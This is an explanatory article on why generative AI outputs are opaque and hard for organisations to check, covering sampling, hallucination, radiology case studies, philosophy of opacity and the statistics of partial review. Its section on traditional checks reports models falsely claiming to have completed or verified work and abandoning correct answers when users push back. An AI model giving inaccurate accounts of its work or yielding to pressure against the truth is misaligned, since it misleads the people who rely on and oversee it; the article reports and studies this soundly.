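# Opacity of generative AI outputs and the difficulty of checking them in organisations

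## How models write answers and how organisations check work

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code in response to an instruction. Products that write text, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on a vast body of writing. Companies, public bodies and universities use these products to draft reports, summarise documents and write code, and someone in the organisation then has to decide whether to rely on the result. Opacity makes that decision harder. It is the difficulty a given person has in finding out how or why a system produced a particular output. Verifiability is the possibility of establishing whether an output is correct, even without knowing how the system produced it. An opaque output can still be verifiable. For example, anyone can use pencil and paper to check a multiplication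 done by a sealed machine.

### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, short strings of characters that may be whole words or fragments of words. It receives the user's instruction, the prompt, as a sequence of tokens. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the name contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. They attribute these wrong answers partly to the model handling fragments rather than letters.

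The model uses the row of tokens to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the row. The model then computes new probabilities from the longer row, and the process repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

Suppose the text so far reads "Last year sales in this market grew by", and the model gives "8" a probability of 0.6, "12" a probability of 0.3 and "9" a probability of 0.1. (A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, most with probabilities near zero.) Ten runs of the same prompt will produce about six 8s, three 12s and one 9. Two runs agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so two colleagues who enter the same prompt will get different growth figures slightly more often than not. Once the model has produced "12",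 it computes everything that follows on the basis of that figure, and a phrase like "the fastest growth in a decade" becomes more probable than it would have been after "8". The rest of the paragraph can therefore fit the figure even when the figure is wrong.

Operators can often set the software to choose the most probable token every time. Answers then vary much less, but in this example the answer will be 8 on every run, even if the true figure is 9.

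Kalai and colleagues saw the variation when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Current products vary too. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 and found the answers mostly accurate, with some inconsistency. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news account of the project, several chatbots correctly gave 2025 as the year of England's last major football trophy on some days but gave 2022 on others. Sampling may not fully explain these differences, since chatbots that search the web can also find different pages on different days.

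### Training, retrieval and chain of thought

The probabilities come from training, which Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, divides into up to three phases. In pretraining, developers have the model predict missing or next words across a very large amount of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve the predictions. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good responses, and alignment tuning uses people's judgements of its answers to make it more helpful and honest. The result is a set of numbers, about 600 billion in DeepSeek-V3, which usually contains no source passage to which a reader could trace a given sentence.

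Retrieval means fetching documents and giving them to the model before or while it answers, so that it can draw on and cite them. Schneider describes a separate program that runs the search and adds the results to the prompt under an instruction such as "Answer based on the following content:". The model then generates tokens as before. Retrieval makes the model much more likely to get recent or obscure facts right, but the model can still misuse a good document. In *Controlling Context*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 engineers at a chip manufacturer about their AI tools. The most common complaint, made by 11 of them, was about how the tools handled documents. For instance, a tool would answer from the cell next to the right one in a table, or from a footnote instead of the main text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) formally describes a related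 problem, in which a pairing that was frequent in the training text can outweigh the evidence in the prompt. If a small firm shares its name with a much larger one, the answer may give the larger firm's figures.

Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues, 2026) notes that it began as a prompting technique and that so-called reasoning models now produce it by default. The model generates this text in the same token-by-token loop as the final answer, and the tokens of the final answer depend on it. It often helps a good deal. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells out DEEPSEEK letter by letter and correctly counts one D. However, the text may not describe what actually produced the answer.

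### Hallucination

A hallucination is plausible generated content that is false or has no basis in any source, such as a reference to a study that does not exist. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave the wrong title and the wrong year, and two also named the wrong university.

The loop of prediction and sampling has no separate step that checks a finished sentence against the facts. A false date that fits the grammar can be nearly as probable as the true one, and the model writes both in the same style. Moss and colleagues illustrate this with the sentences "William I of the Netherlands became king of Holland in 1806" and "King Louis Bonaparte became king of Holland in 1806". The second is true, but a reader who doesn't know the history can't tell that from the wording.

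One might blame errors in the training text, and these do contribute. But Kalai and colleagues proved that a model will produce falsehoods after pretraining even if the text contained none. Their proof compares generating statements with the easier job of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Leaving aside terms that are usually small, they show that

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting.

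Models can easily tell correct statements from incorrect ones where the facts follow a pattern, as in spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so learning a million of them does not help a model predict another. For facts of this sort, the minimum error rate is roughly the share that appears exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Business documents contain many such facts, such as the turnover of a minor competitor. This minimum applies to models that have only been pretrained, and Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable, because a system can answer "I don't know". Most tests of models give no credit for that answer, which is one reason models keep guessing.

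Error rates are falling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users had flagged mistakes by earlier models. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), even the best model scored only 54 on an index of factual recall and hallucination that runs from −100 to +100.

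### The traditional checks

Long before language models existed, managers had ways to judge a report without redoing the work. They could ask the author how a figure was produced, trace claims to their original sources, or read the working papers, such as notes, spreadsheets and interview records. They also considered the author's track record and the quality of the prose, on the assumption that people who write carelessly also research carelessly. A generated document weakens all five checks, some more than others.

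Well-written prose has probably lost the most value as a sign of good work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) and estimated from word patterns which authors had used a language model. More complex writing, meaning longer sentences and words, went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a worse chance among papers with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 conference submissions showed the same reversal. This measure of complexity isn't quite what a manager means by good writing, and the data stop in June 2024. Hiring shows a similar loss. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined a freelance job platform that introduced a one-click cover-letter tool in 2023. Afterwards, the correlation between how closely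 a letter fitted the job and whether the employer responded fell by 52%. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) suggests a likely reason, which is that applicants who put in more effort sent stronger applications before the AI tools, but more effort went with weaker applications when the tool was used.

The employers whom Cui and colleagues studied turned to reputation instead, and the correlation between callbacks and workers' scores for past jobs rose by 22%. Kusumegi and colleagues expect journal editors to rely on authors' standing in a similar way. When a model wrote the document, it isn't obvious whose record to consult. The model behind a product may change while the product's name stays the same. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the 29 October version of GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, made more factual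 errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. An organisation can avoid such changes if its supplier offers a fixed version.

Even if a model's version stays fixed, its track record applies only to the kinds of question it was tested on. Stanford HAI's *Reading today's headlines through AI* describes an audit in which researchers tested six chatbots on same-day BBC stories in February 2026. Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the BBC's regional services, but 79.3% for the Hindi service. However, the researchers asked each chatbot 150 questions a day for two weeks, which is far more testing than employers give human analysts. Track record may therefore be the one check that organisations could make stronger for models than it was for people, if they measure it.

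Asking a model about a report it wrote is a weaker check than asking a human analyst, who can remember phoning the trade association. The model generates a new reply from the report and the question, and may draw on a log of searches if the session still contains one. Challenging a model can also make it abandon a correct answer. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* describes University College London research in which users disputed correct answers about climate science. All 15 models eventually gave way, and in eight out of ten cases where an answer changed, the first mild objection was enough. So if a model retracts a claim when a manager asks "are you sure?", the manager has learned very little about whether the claim was true.

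A model's assurance that it has completed or verified something can also be false. OpenAI tests for this using coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports. At the highest reasoning setting, the rate of false reports for GPT-6 Astra was a quarter of that for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a large improvement but still leaves some. The employee who typed the prompt can also answer questions, but perhaps only about the prompt.

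Working papers exist only if the product keeps them. Chains of thought resemble them, and a record of the pages retrieved can serve some of the same purposes. An error in the Full Fact project shows why such records matter. TRT Haber reports that on 4 August Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. The fact-checkers established that this was the total up to 1 August, 14,526, minus July's 2,316. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes one day of August. A reviewer can spot that error quickly if the working is visible, but has to reconstruct the subtraction first if given only the number.

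Checking the cited sources still works best, because it doesn't depend on the author, but the sources have to exist. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, researchers repeated old tests on 20 models and found that the newest almost never cite nonexistent work. Fabricated references in scientific papers have nevertheless increased since 2023, probably in part because people also use older models. Such references have also appeared in consulting firms' reports to clients. Even a real source may not support the claim it is cited for.

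Some trades rely less on any of this because they test the product directly. None of the 17 chip engineers whom Moss and colleagues interviewed saw inaccuracy as a reason to avoid the tools. Code review, visual inspection and unit tests (small automatic tests of single pieces of code) catch errors whether a person or a model made them, though there is no unit test for a written claim such as "sales grew by 12 per cent". In chip design, verification takes more than half of the development effort. The engineers also kept pieces of generated code small, one of them at 10 to 20 lines, because their usual checks did not work well on large blocks. Their view may not be typical, since they all worked for one firm, which also employed the interviewers, and most were heavy users of the tools.

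### A briefing awaiting approval

Suppose an analyst at a company that is thinking of entering a new market asks a language model for a briefing. The model returns a few clean pages with 40 factual claims about market size, growth rates, competitors' turnover and the dates of rule changes. Two of the claims are false. The company will act on the briefing once a manager approves it, but the manager doesn't know how many claims are false, and the two false ones read exactly like the rest.

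Two errors in 40 claims means 95% accuracy, about what good systems achieved in 2026 on one fairly demanding test. In the news audit that Stanford HAI published, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly and Grok 4 answered 95.0%. Those were multiple-choice questions, probably easier than writing a briefing from scratch, but stronger models have come out since. Based on these results, the manager could expect about two errors in a document of this length but would not know where they were. Tracing all 40 claims to reliable sources should find them, but it may take as much time as the analyst saved. A manager who checks only a handful may well miss both.

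## Kinds of opacity

The manager with the 40-claim briefing cannot see how the model arrived at any of the claims. The supplier could already reveal some of what is hidden, but nobody yet knows how to reveal the rest, so it matters what is hidden, from whom and why.

### Secrecy, literacy and scale

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of machine learning to three sources. The first is secrecy. A company may hide its methods from competitors or from people who would exploit them, such as spammers trying to get past a spam filter. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most people can't read code even when they have access to it. The third is the scale and complexity of learned models. A model's numbers come from an automatic search for whatever predicts well, and they need not correspond to steps a person would recognise as reasoning,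 so even the engineers who built the model may be unable to explain an output.

A contract or a law can overcome secrecy, and an organisation that lacks technical literacy can hire someone who has it, but these remedies don't help with scale. An engineer at the company that made the model can obtain and read its code, and so faces only the obstacle of scale, whereas the manager probably faces all three. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), on machine learning in astronomy, likewise treats opacity as something that can arise for some users of an algorithm and not for others.

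### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers often start from the definition that Humphreys (2009) gave for scientific simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time, meaning roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. These steps can vary from person to person. One mathematician may consider a line of a proof essential to the justification, while another finds it too trivial to write down.

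This definition is very easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) points out that even the way a printer binds a book is opaque in this sense to some people. Humphreys therefore also defined essential epistemic opacity, which exists when a person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements of a process. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which applies his definitions to AI, takes "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power. On that reading, better tools could make some essentially opaque processes less opaque.

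*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) gives two reasons why a person may not know the steps of a computation. They may have no access to the steps, or they may have access but not enough time to check them all. For example, anyone can download the roughly 600 billion numbers that make up DeepSeek-V3, but reading them at one per second would take about 19,000 years.

Even a very patient reader would learn little from the numbers inside a language model. In a spreadsheet, one cell holds the growth rate and another the price, but no single number in the model stands for the growth of a market. Humphreys later called this representational opacity. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), it means that nobody can tell how a neural network represents the thing it makes predictions about.

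*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that only the trained model is opaque, not the training procedure, which students often program for themselves in a first course on machine learning. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) adopts her distinction. Algorithmic transparency means knowing the general rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how its code or numbers carry out those rules, and runtime transparency means knowing what happened on a particular run. Deep learning models lack algorithmic and structural transparency, but an organisation can get a fair amount of runtime transparency by saving the prompt, the model version and the retrieved pages. Such a record might show that the search program fetched last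 year's market report instead of this year's.

### What generative products add

Much of the opacity of commercial language models comes from their developers' choices. The leading developers disclose little about their training data, so a customer cannot find out whether a model learned about a market from official statistics or from forum posts. The customer also cannot rule out that the training data included the questions in a published test, which would make the model's score on that test a poor guide to how well it answers new questions.

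Developers may also withhold the chain of thought. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users only a summary of this text. A summary can leave out the detail a reviewer needs, such as a subtraction that uses the wrong dates. A supplier can also replace the model behind a product without announcing it, so a company's test results from March may not apply in May.

When outputs vary between runs, there may be no hidden reason why one output appeared instead of another. For example, the software might have drawn "12" from the model that gave "8" a probability of 0.6 and "12" a probability of 0.3 as last year's sales growth. A complete account of the model would explain the two probabilities, but only the random draw would explain why the briefing has 12 instead of 8. An engineer who had saved the random number could repeat the draw but would learn nothing about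 sales by doing so.

Generative AI also makes a lack of technical literacy a problem for more people. Schneider observes that it blurs the line between users and developers, because people who can't program can now build applications by uploading documents and writing instructions. An employee who sets up an assistant for the sales team this way may not realise that the model receives only the excerpts that a search program fetches, and so may be unable to tell colleagues why the assistant didn't use a particular document.

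### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied how professionals deal with opacity in their daily work. Starting in January 2019, they spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. They documented over 1,000 diagnoses made with and without AI, and conducted 33 interviews.

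The radiologists worked in three departments, each with its own AI tool. In chest imaging, the tool circled possible lung nodules, which are small growths that may be cancerous, on CT scans. The breast imaging tool marked areas on mammograms that it classified as malignant. In paediatrics, the tool estimated a child's bone age from a hand x-ray, which helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. All three tools used neural networks and had good published results, but their outputs came without reasons. The radiologists formed their own opinion before they opened the tool's result.

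In most cases the result differed from that opinion. The chest and breast tools often marked areas the radiologist had passed over, and the radiologist could not tell why. One breast radiologist noticed that the tool had marked some calcifications (tiny flecks of calcium) but not others that looked identical to her. In all three departments, the unexplained disagreement left radiologists less certain than before.

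Only the chest radiologists, who were diagnosing lung cancer, regularly integrated the results into their final judgements. They used what Lebovitz and colleagues call AI interrogation practices, in which experts relate a tool's results to their own judgements. A radiologist would zoom in on the marked area, scroll through the neighbouring slices of the scan, change the contrast to judge the density of the tissue and look at the patient's earlier scans. One doctor examined three areas that the tool had circled but he had not flagged, then rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another recognised two marked areas as normal bone protruding from the chest wall, and was more confident in his own reading afterwards.

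All this took extra time, even on simple cases, though Lebovitz and colleagues give no figure in minutes. The chest radiologists thought the time well spent because the tool occasionally caught a nodule they had missed. *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019) had already described the trade-off, using the same fieldwork. The AI tools turned routine decisions into non-routine ones, and radiologists had to weigh a slower diagnosis against a possibly more accurate one.

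The breast radiologists each evaluated more than 100 patients a day, averaging under three minutes per case, and they usually glanced at the tool's marks and dismissed them as false alarms. The paediatric radiologists had only a single x-ray and a textbook with one standard image for each year of age, while the tool gave results to the month, such as 11 years 8 months. They looked at the same two pictures again and rarely changed their minds.

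The three tools were about equally opaque, so opacity can't explain why one department used its tool and the others did not. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that use depended on how much the tool could reduce the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had and how rich their other evidence was. Three departments are too few to separate these influences. The study also didn't establish that the chest radiologists' diagnoses became more accurate.

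The interrogation practices did not reveal how the chest tool reached its results. The doctor who accepted two of the three circles never learned how the tool had picked them. He checked them against the CT scan, which was detailed enough to satisfy him. In paediatrics, some of the opacity was avoidable. Published material on the bone-age algorithm showed that it could produce maps of the parts of the x-ray that most affected a result, but Urbanside had not implemented them.

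### From scans to generated text

The hospital's tools were predictive, and each answered one fixed question about one patient's images, whereas a language model may make 40 different claims in a single document. The radiologists also had the relevant evidence on the screen, but the evidence for a competitor's turnover may be in a foreign company register. The tools stayed the same throughout the study, because American rules did not allow an approved medical AI system to change unless the vendor obtained approval for the new version. Most office software comes with no guarantee that it will stay the same.

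The biggest difference may be that the radiologists already had an opinion. When the tool circled an unexpected place, they knew that either they or the tool had made a mistake. A manager who reads that a competitor turned over €40 million usually has no figure in mind, and so is unlikely to notice if the claim is false. Readers may therefore doubt generated text less than the radiologists doubted their tools, even when they should doubt it more. One remedy is to have reviewers write down rough estimates of the most important figures before they open the document.

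Checking generated reports also takes time and separate evidence. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that managers who buy AI tools for efficiency may press experts to spend less time on each judgement, which makes the experts more likely to accept or ignore the results without much thought. The same could easily happen with generated reports if a company counts the hours saved on writing but doesn't set any aside for review.

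### Does opacity make an output unverifiable?

A common argument runs from "the process is opaque" to "the output cannot be verified". Applied to the briefing, it needs two premises:

1. The manager cannot find out how the model produced the briefing.
2. Nobody can establish that an output is correct without finding out how the system produced it.

If both premises are true, the manager cannot verify the briefing. The first is mostly true, although saved prompts and retrieved pages would reveal part of the process. The second is not true in general, and a computer-checked proof is the clearest counterexample.

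Suppose an AI model writes a proof of a theorem in mathematical physics and a computer program checks it. The theorem and the proof are in a formal language, and the program accepts each line of the proof only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. The model is opaque, but that doesn't matter here because the check doesn't depend on how the model came up with each line. The proof may also be far too long for a person to survey in Durán and Formanek's sense, but the program can survey it instead.

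People still need grounds for trusting the checking program, and the soundness of mathematics alone does not provide them. The philosophers John Symons and Ramón Alvarado, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, note that we trust a mathematician because of evidence about that person's abilities, and they ask for the same kind of evidence about machines. Proof checkers do well by this standard because the part that must be correct can be quite small and many people can test it.

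The other job is to confirm that the formal statement means what its writers intended. In Lean, a widely used formal language, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose someone enters a company's revenue and costs as natural numbers and asks an AI to prove that revenue minus costs is never negative. The proof will pass the check even if the company's costs exceed its revenue. For the physics theorem, someone who knows the subject has to read the definitions and confirm that they describe the theory physicists have in mind.

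A forecast from a fully open model is the opposite case. Suppose a company predicts next year's sales by multiplying this year's by 1.08 in a spreadsheet that every employee can read. Employees can check the multiplication and question the 8%, but they can't know whether the forecast is correct until next year's sales figures are in. If the forecast is a probability, such as a 70% chance of growth, even those figures won't settle whether 70% was right.

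Publishing a neural network would not make it intelligible. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that such networks are in one sense fully transparent, because they are mathematical functions that anyone with the parameters can write down and compute. Durán and Formanek distinguish two kinds of test. One checks whether a program computes its equations correctly, and openness helps a great deal with that. The other checks whether the equations fit the world, which requires observations.

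A human expert who cannot put a judgement into words is a more familiar case. Dr. C, a breast radiologist at Urbanside, examined a small oval patch that was probably normal tissue. It was sharply defined and had not changed for years, but its shape made her uneasy, and she called the patient back for more tests. She could not fully explain her concern, and her colleagues could not inspect her reasoning directly. Further tests can still show whether such a concern was justified. Without follow-up, her judgement is hard to verify, however well she explains it.

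So an output can be verifiable even when the process that produced it is opaque, and an open process doesn't guarantee that the output can be verified. But premise 2 does hold for some claims. If a report states that most of the customers interviewed disliked a product, the evidence is the interviews themselves. A reader who can't get the recordings or notes could check the claim only by interviewing the customers again. Opacity is most harmful when the hidden process is the only route to the evidence. It is much less harmful when the claim is about the turnover of a competitor that files public accounts, because the reader can check the figure there.

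### Human experts and track records

Organisations cannot fully inspect the reasoning of the people they rely on, but those people can question each other, so demanding transparency from AI may not be a double standard. Lebovitz and colleagues accept that human experts can't fully explain themselves, since much of their knowledge is tacit. However, they observed that radiologists who disagreed would question each other, drawing on their shared training, and often reconciled their views. They could not question the AI tools at Urbanside in this way. Language models can answer such questions, but the fluent reasons they give are not necessarily what led to their answers.

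Radiologists also trusted colleagues for their track records rather than their explanations. Lebovitz describes a breast radiologist who took a tricky case to a colleague who was known for excellent judgment and called back only 6% of patients for more tests, far better than the department's average. The bioethicist Alex John London defended this kind of trust in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. London argued that medicine should judge AI systems the same way, putting proven accuracy ahead of explanation.

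The underlying view, reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, used the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes the next cup more likely to be good, while a good cup from a bad machine is luck. Durán and Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism. They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: formal tests of the program and its fit with observations, agreement between differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

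In this version of reliabilism, a good track record is only part of what justifies a belief. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and shows why accuracy isn't enough, using a classifier that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photographs, roughly 1,120 of them of people without convictions, to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still holds that facial traits don't justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Researchers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing the data and settings, and no sound body of science supports inferring criminality from faces.

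The classifier's results on the original photographs are also a poor guide to how often it would be right about the people it flags in a population where criminals are rarer. Suppose it labels 95% of each group correctly. In the original photographs, where about 40% of the people had convictions or were wanted, it would be right about 93% of those it called criminals. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 are criminals, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of the people it flagged would be criminals.

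The main problem with relying on track records for generative AI is that reliability on one task may not carry over to another. Durán and Formanek expect a reliable process to remain reliable in a similar situation, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states the theory for a process used for a particular task. On that account, reliability gives a person reasons to use an output, but new evidence can defeat those reasons. A multiplication program does much the same thing every day, but a language model may summarise a contract and then estimate the size of a market, and it isn't clear how similar those tasks are. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that earlier models had passed medical tests but showed limitations in real-world use. At Urbanside, a hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, the bone-age tool had matched radiologists'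 "normal" or "abnormal" verdicts in over 95% of published test cases. Agreeing on the age itself is a harder test, even though it starts from the same x-ray, and the tool's estimates roughly agreed with those of the hospital's radiologists in only about a third of the observed cases.

Other critics argue that reliabilists ask too little about errors. According to *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025), computational reliabilism will remain inadequate for rigorous science unless it considers the nature and source of a model's errors. Alvarado similarly holds that opacity matters most when someone is trying to understand how a system fails. A manager who knows only a system's success rate doesn't know where to look for its false claims.

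An organisation can answer part of this criticism without examining the model's inner workings, by recording its accuracy separately for each task. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time when it copies turnover from filed accounts and 83% when it estimates the size of a market. A briefing with 30 turnover figures and 10 market estimates will contain two errors on average (0.3 + 1.7), which is the same 95% accuracy as before. But a manager who has both rates knows to check the ten market estimates first.

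## Correctness and the cost of checking

To check the ten market estimates, a manager first needs a ground truth, which is the standard for judging whether an output is correct. It can be an answer key, a source document or an expert's verdict. Claims in the same briefing can need different standards, and some have no standard yet.

### Four standards of correctness

Some claims have an exact key, meaning a single right answer that any competent checker would reach. Examples are the sum of a column of figures and the date a new rule took effect. Checking such a claim takes little skill once the reviewer has the key, although keys sometimes contain mistakes.

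Other claims rest on a source. If the briefing attributes a growth rate of 12% to a trade association's annual report, the reviewer can open the report and look for the figure. This tests source support, which is whether a cited source backs the claim attached to it. A supported claim can still be false, because the association may have miscalculated. It is also possible that the market did grow by 12% but the report doesn't mention it, in which case the claim is true but unsupported.

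Checking a claim such as "the market leader's product would be hard to copy" requires expert judgement. The company can ask engineers who know the industry, but they may disagree, and there may be no further test to settle the matter. A forecast of next year's sales cannot yet be compared with actual figures.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth by choosing what to measure, which categories to use and who assigns them. One of their examples is a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When the researchers merged the types into five and trained a new model, accuracy rose to 92%. Which score is the right one depends on whether a mission planner needs all 14 types. Market estimates have the same problem, because their correctness depends on a decision about which products count as part of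 the market.

### Expert labels as an answer key

Developers often measure a system's accuracy by asking experts to label a set of examples and counting how often the system agrees with the labels. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of a hiring tool that learns from candidates labelled "good candidate" or "not a good candidate". A high score for such a tool means that it agrees with the people who labelled the candidates.

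Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, describe how managers at Urbanside, a hospital, discovered this problem. The researchers spent 11 months in 2019 following 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, who were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. The published scores looked excellent. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the bone-age tool scored 0.989 and a mammogram tool scored 0.93. But all five tools disappointed the managers when the hospital tried them on its own patients. The tool for outlining brain tumours on scans, for example, included part of the scalp.

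The managers first asked how well qualified the labellers were, and after the trials they asked how the labellers had worked. For the mammogram tool, the experts had judged each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, so that people and software would have the same information. A radiologist who did that with a real patient would be committing malpractice. For brain tumours, the managers argued about one of the hospital's own expert labels. The field has several ways of drawing a tumour's edge, which give different outlines, and the managers would have drawn this one differently. For bone age, no outside test could show which radiologist was right.

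Lebovitz and colleagues describe a gap between know-what and know-how. A label records an expert's conclusion but not the comparisons, extra scans and conversations through which experts become sure enough to act. Even where a better standard than the expert's label exists, applying it can be slow and expensive. A biopsy can confirm a suspected breast cancer, but finding out that a scan missed a cancer takes at least a year of follow-up.

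The hospital's trials had the same weakness as the published scores, because the managers mostly compared the tools with labels from one or two of their own radiologists. The poor results therefore show that the tools disagreed with the radiologists, but the tools may have been wrong in only some of those cases. If experts' labels are wrong 10% of the time, a perfect tool will score 90%, while a tool that matches every label, including the wrong ones, will score 100%.

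Urbanside went ahead with three of the five tools anyway. Its managers thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it. Another tool moved urgent chest x-rays to the front of the queue, and some false alarms did little harm there because radiologists would still read every x-ray. Whether a doubtful standard is good enough therefore depends on how the output is used.

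### What a partial check shows

Suppose all 40 claims in the briefing do have a usable standard, but the manager has time to check only five. This would be a bounded check, a review that examines only some of an output's claims. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) work out how much a reviewer learns when such a check finds nothing wrong.

Take a flawed briefing first, with two false claims among the 40. There are 658,008 ways to choose five claims from 40, and 501,942 of them avoid both false ones. If the manager chooses at random, the chance of missing both is therefore 501,942 / 658,008, or about 0.76. For n claims, of which f are false and b are checked, the probability that a flawed document passes is

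q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from n.

The manager also needs a prior, p, which is the probability that the briefing is sound before anyone checks it. Suppose half of all such briefings are sound and the other half have two false claims each. Out of 1,000 briefings, all 500 sound ones will pass, but so will about 381 of the 500 flawed ones. Only 500 of the 881 that pass are sound, which is 57%. The general formula is

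probability that a document is sound after a pass = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Checking five claims and finding them all correct raises the manager's confidence from 50% to only 57%. Reaching 90% would take 27 checks with no errors found. A manager who started at 90% would gain about two percentage points from five correct claims.

Whether 57% is enough depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak show that accepting a document that has passed a check makes sense if the probability that it is sound is at least L / (V + L), where V is the value of accepting a sound document and L is the loss from accepting a flawed one. If a sound briefing would earn the company €100,000 and a flawed one would cost it €900,000, the threshold is 90%. If the amounts were equal, the threshold would be 50% and the manager could approve the briefing without checking anything.

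Both of these priors are probably too generous. If a model gets each claim right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all 40 claims are right is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. After five claims turn out to be correct, the chance that the other 35 are also correct is 17%. A prior of 50% would require 98.3% accuracy on each claim, and a prior of 90% would require 99.7%. In practice errors tend to cluster, because a model that has written one wrong figure may write several sentences that fit it. Clustering makes a flawless briefing somewhat more likely than 13% at the same average accuracy.

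A manager learns far more from a failed check than from a pass. One false claim proves that the briefing is flawed and gives the manager reason to look closely at the surrounding sentences.

### Longer documents

The following table applies the formulas to documents of different lengths. Each flawed document has two false claims, the reviewer checks five claims, and the prior is 50%. The last column gives the number of checks needed for 90% confidence.

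| Claims in the document | Flawed documents that pass | Chance that a document is sound after a pass | Checks needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 53 |

As the document grows, it becomes more likely to pass, and passing is weaker evidence that it is correct. Someone could make a weak report more likely to pass by adding undisputed facts, such as the population and capital of every country it mentions. To keep 90% confidence, the reviewer has to check about two-thirds of the claims whatever the document's length, so the work grows almost in proportion to the length.

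The effect is strongest when a longer document has the same number of errors as a shorter one. If errors increase in proportion to length, the chance of missing them all barely changes. Five random checks will miss all four false claims in a briefing of 80 claims 77% of the time, hardly more often than they miss two in 40. But the longer document is then less likely to be free of errors.

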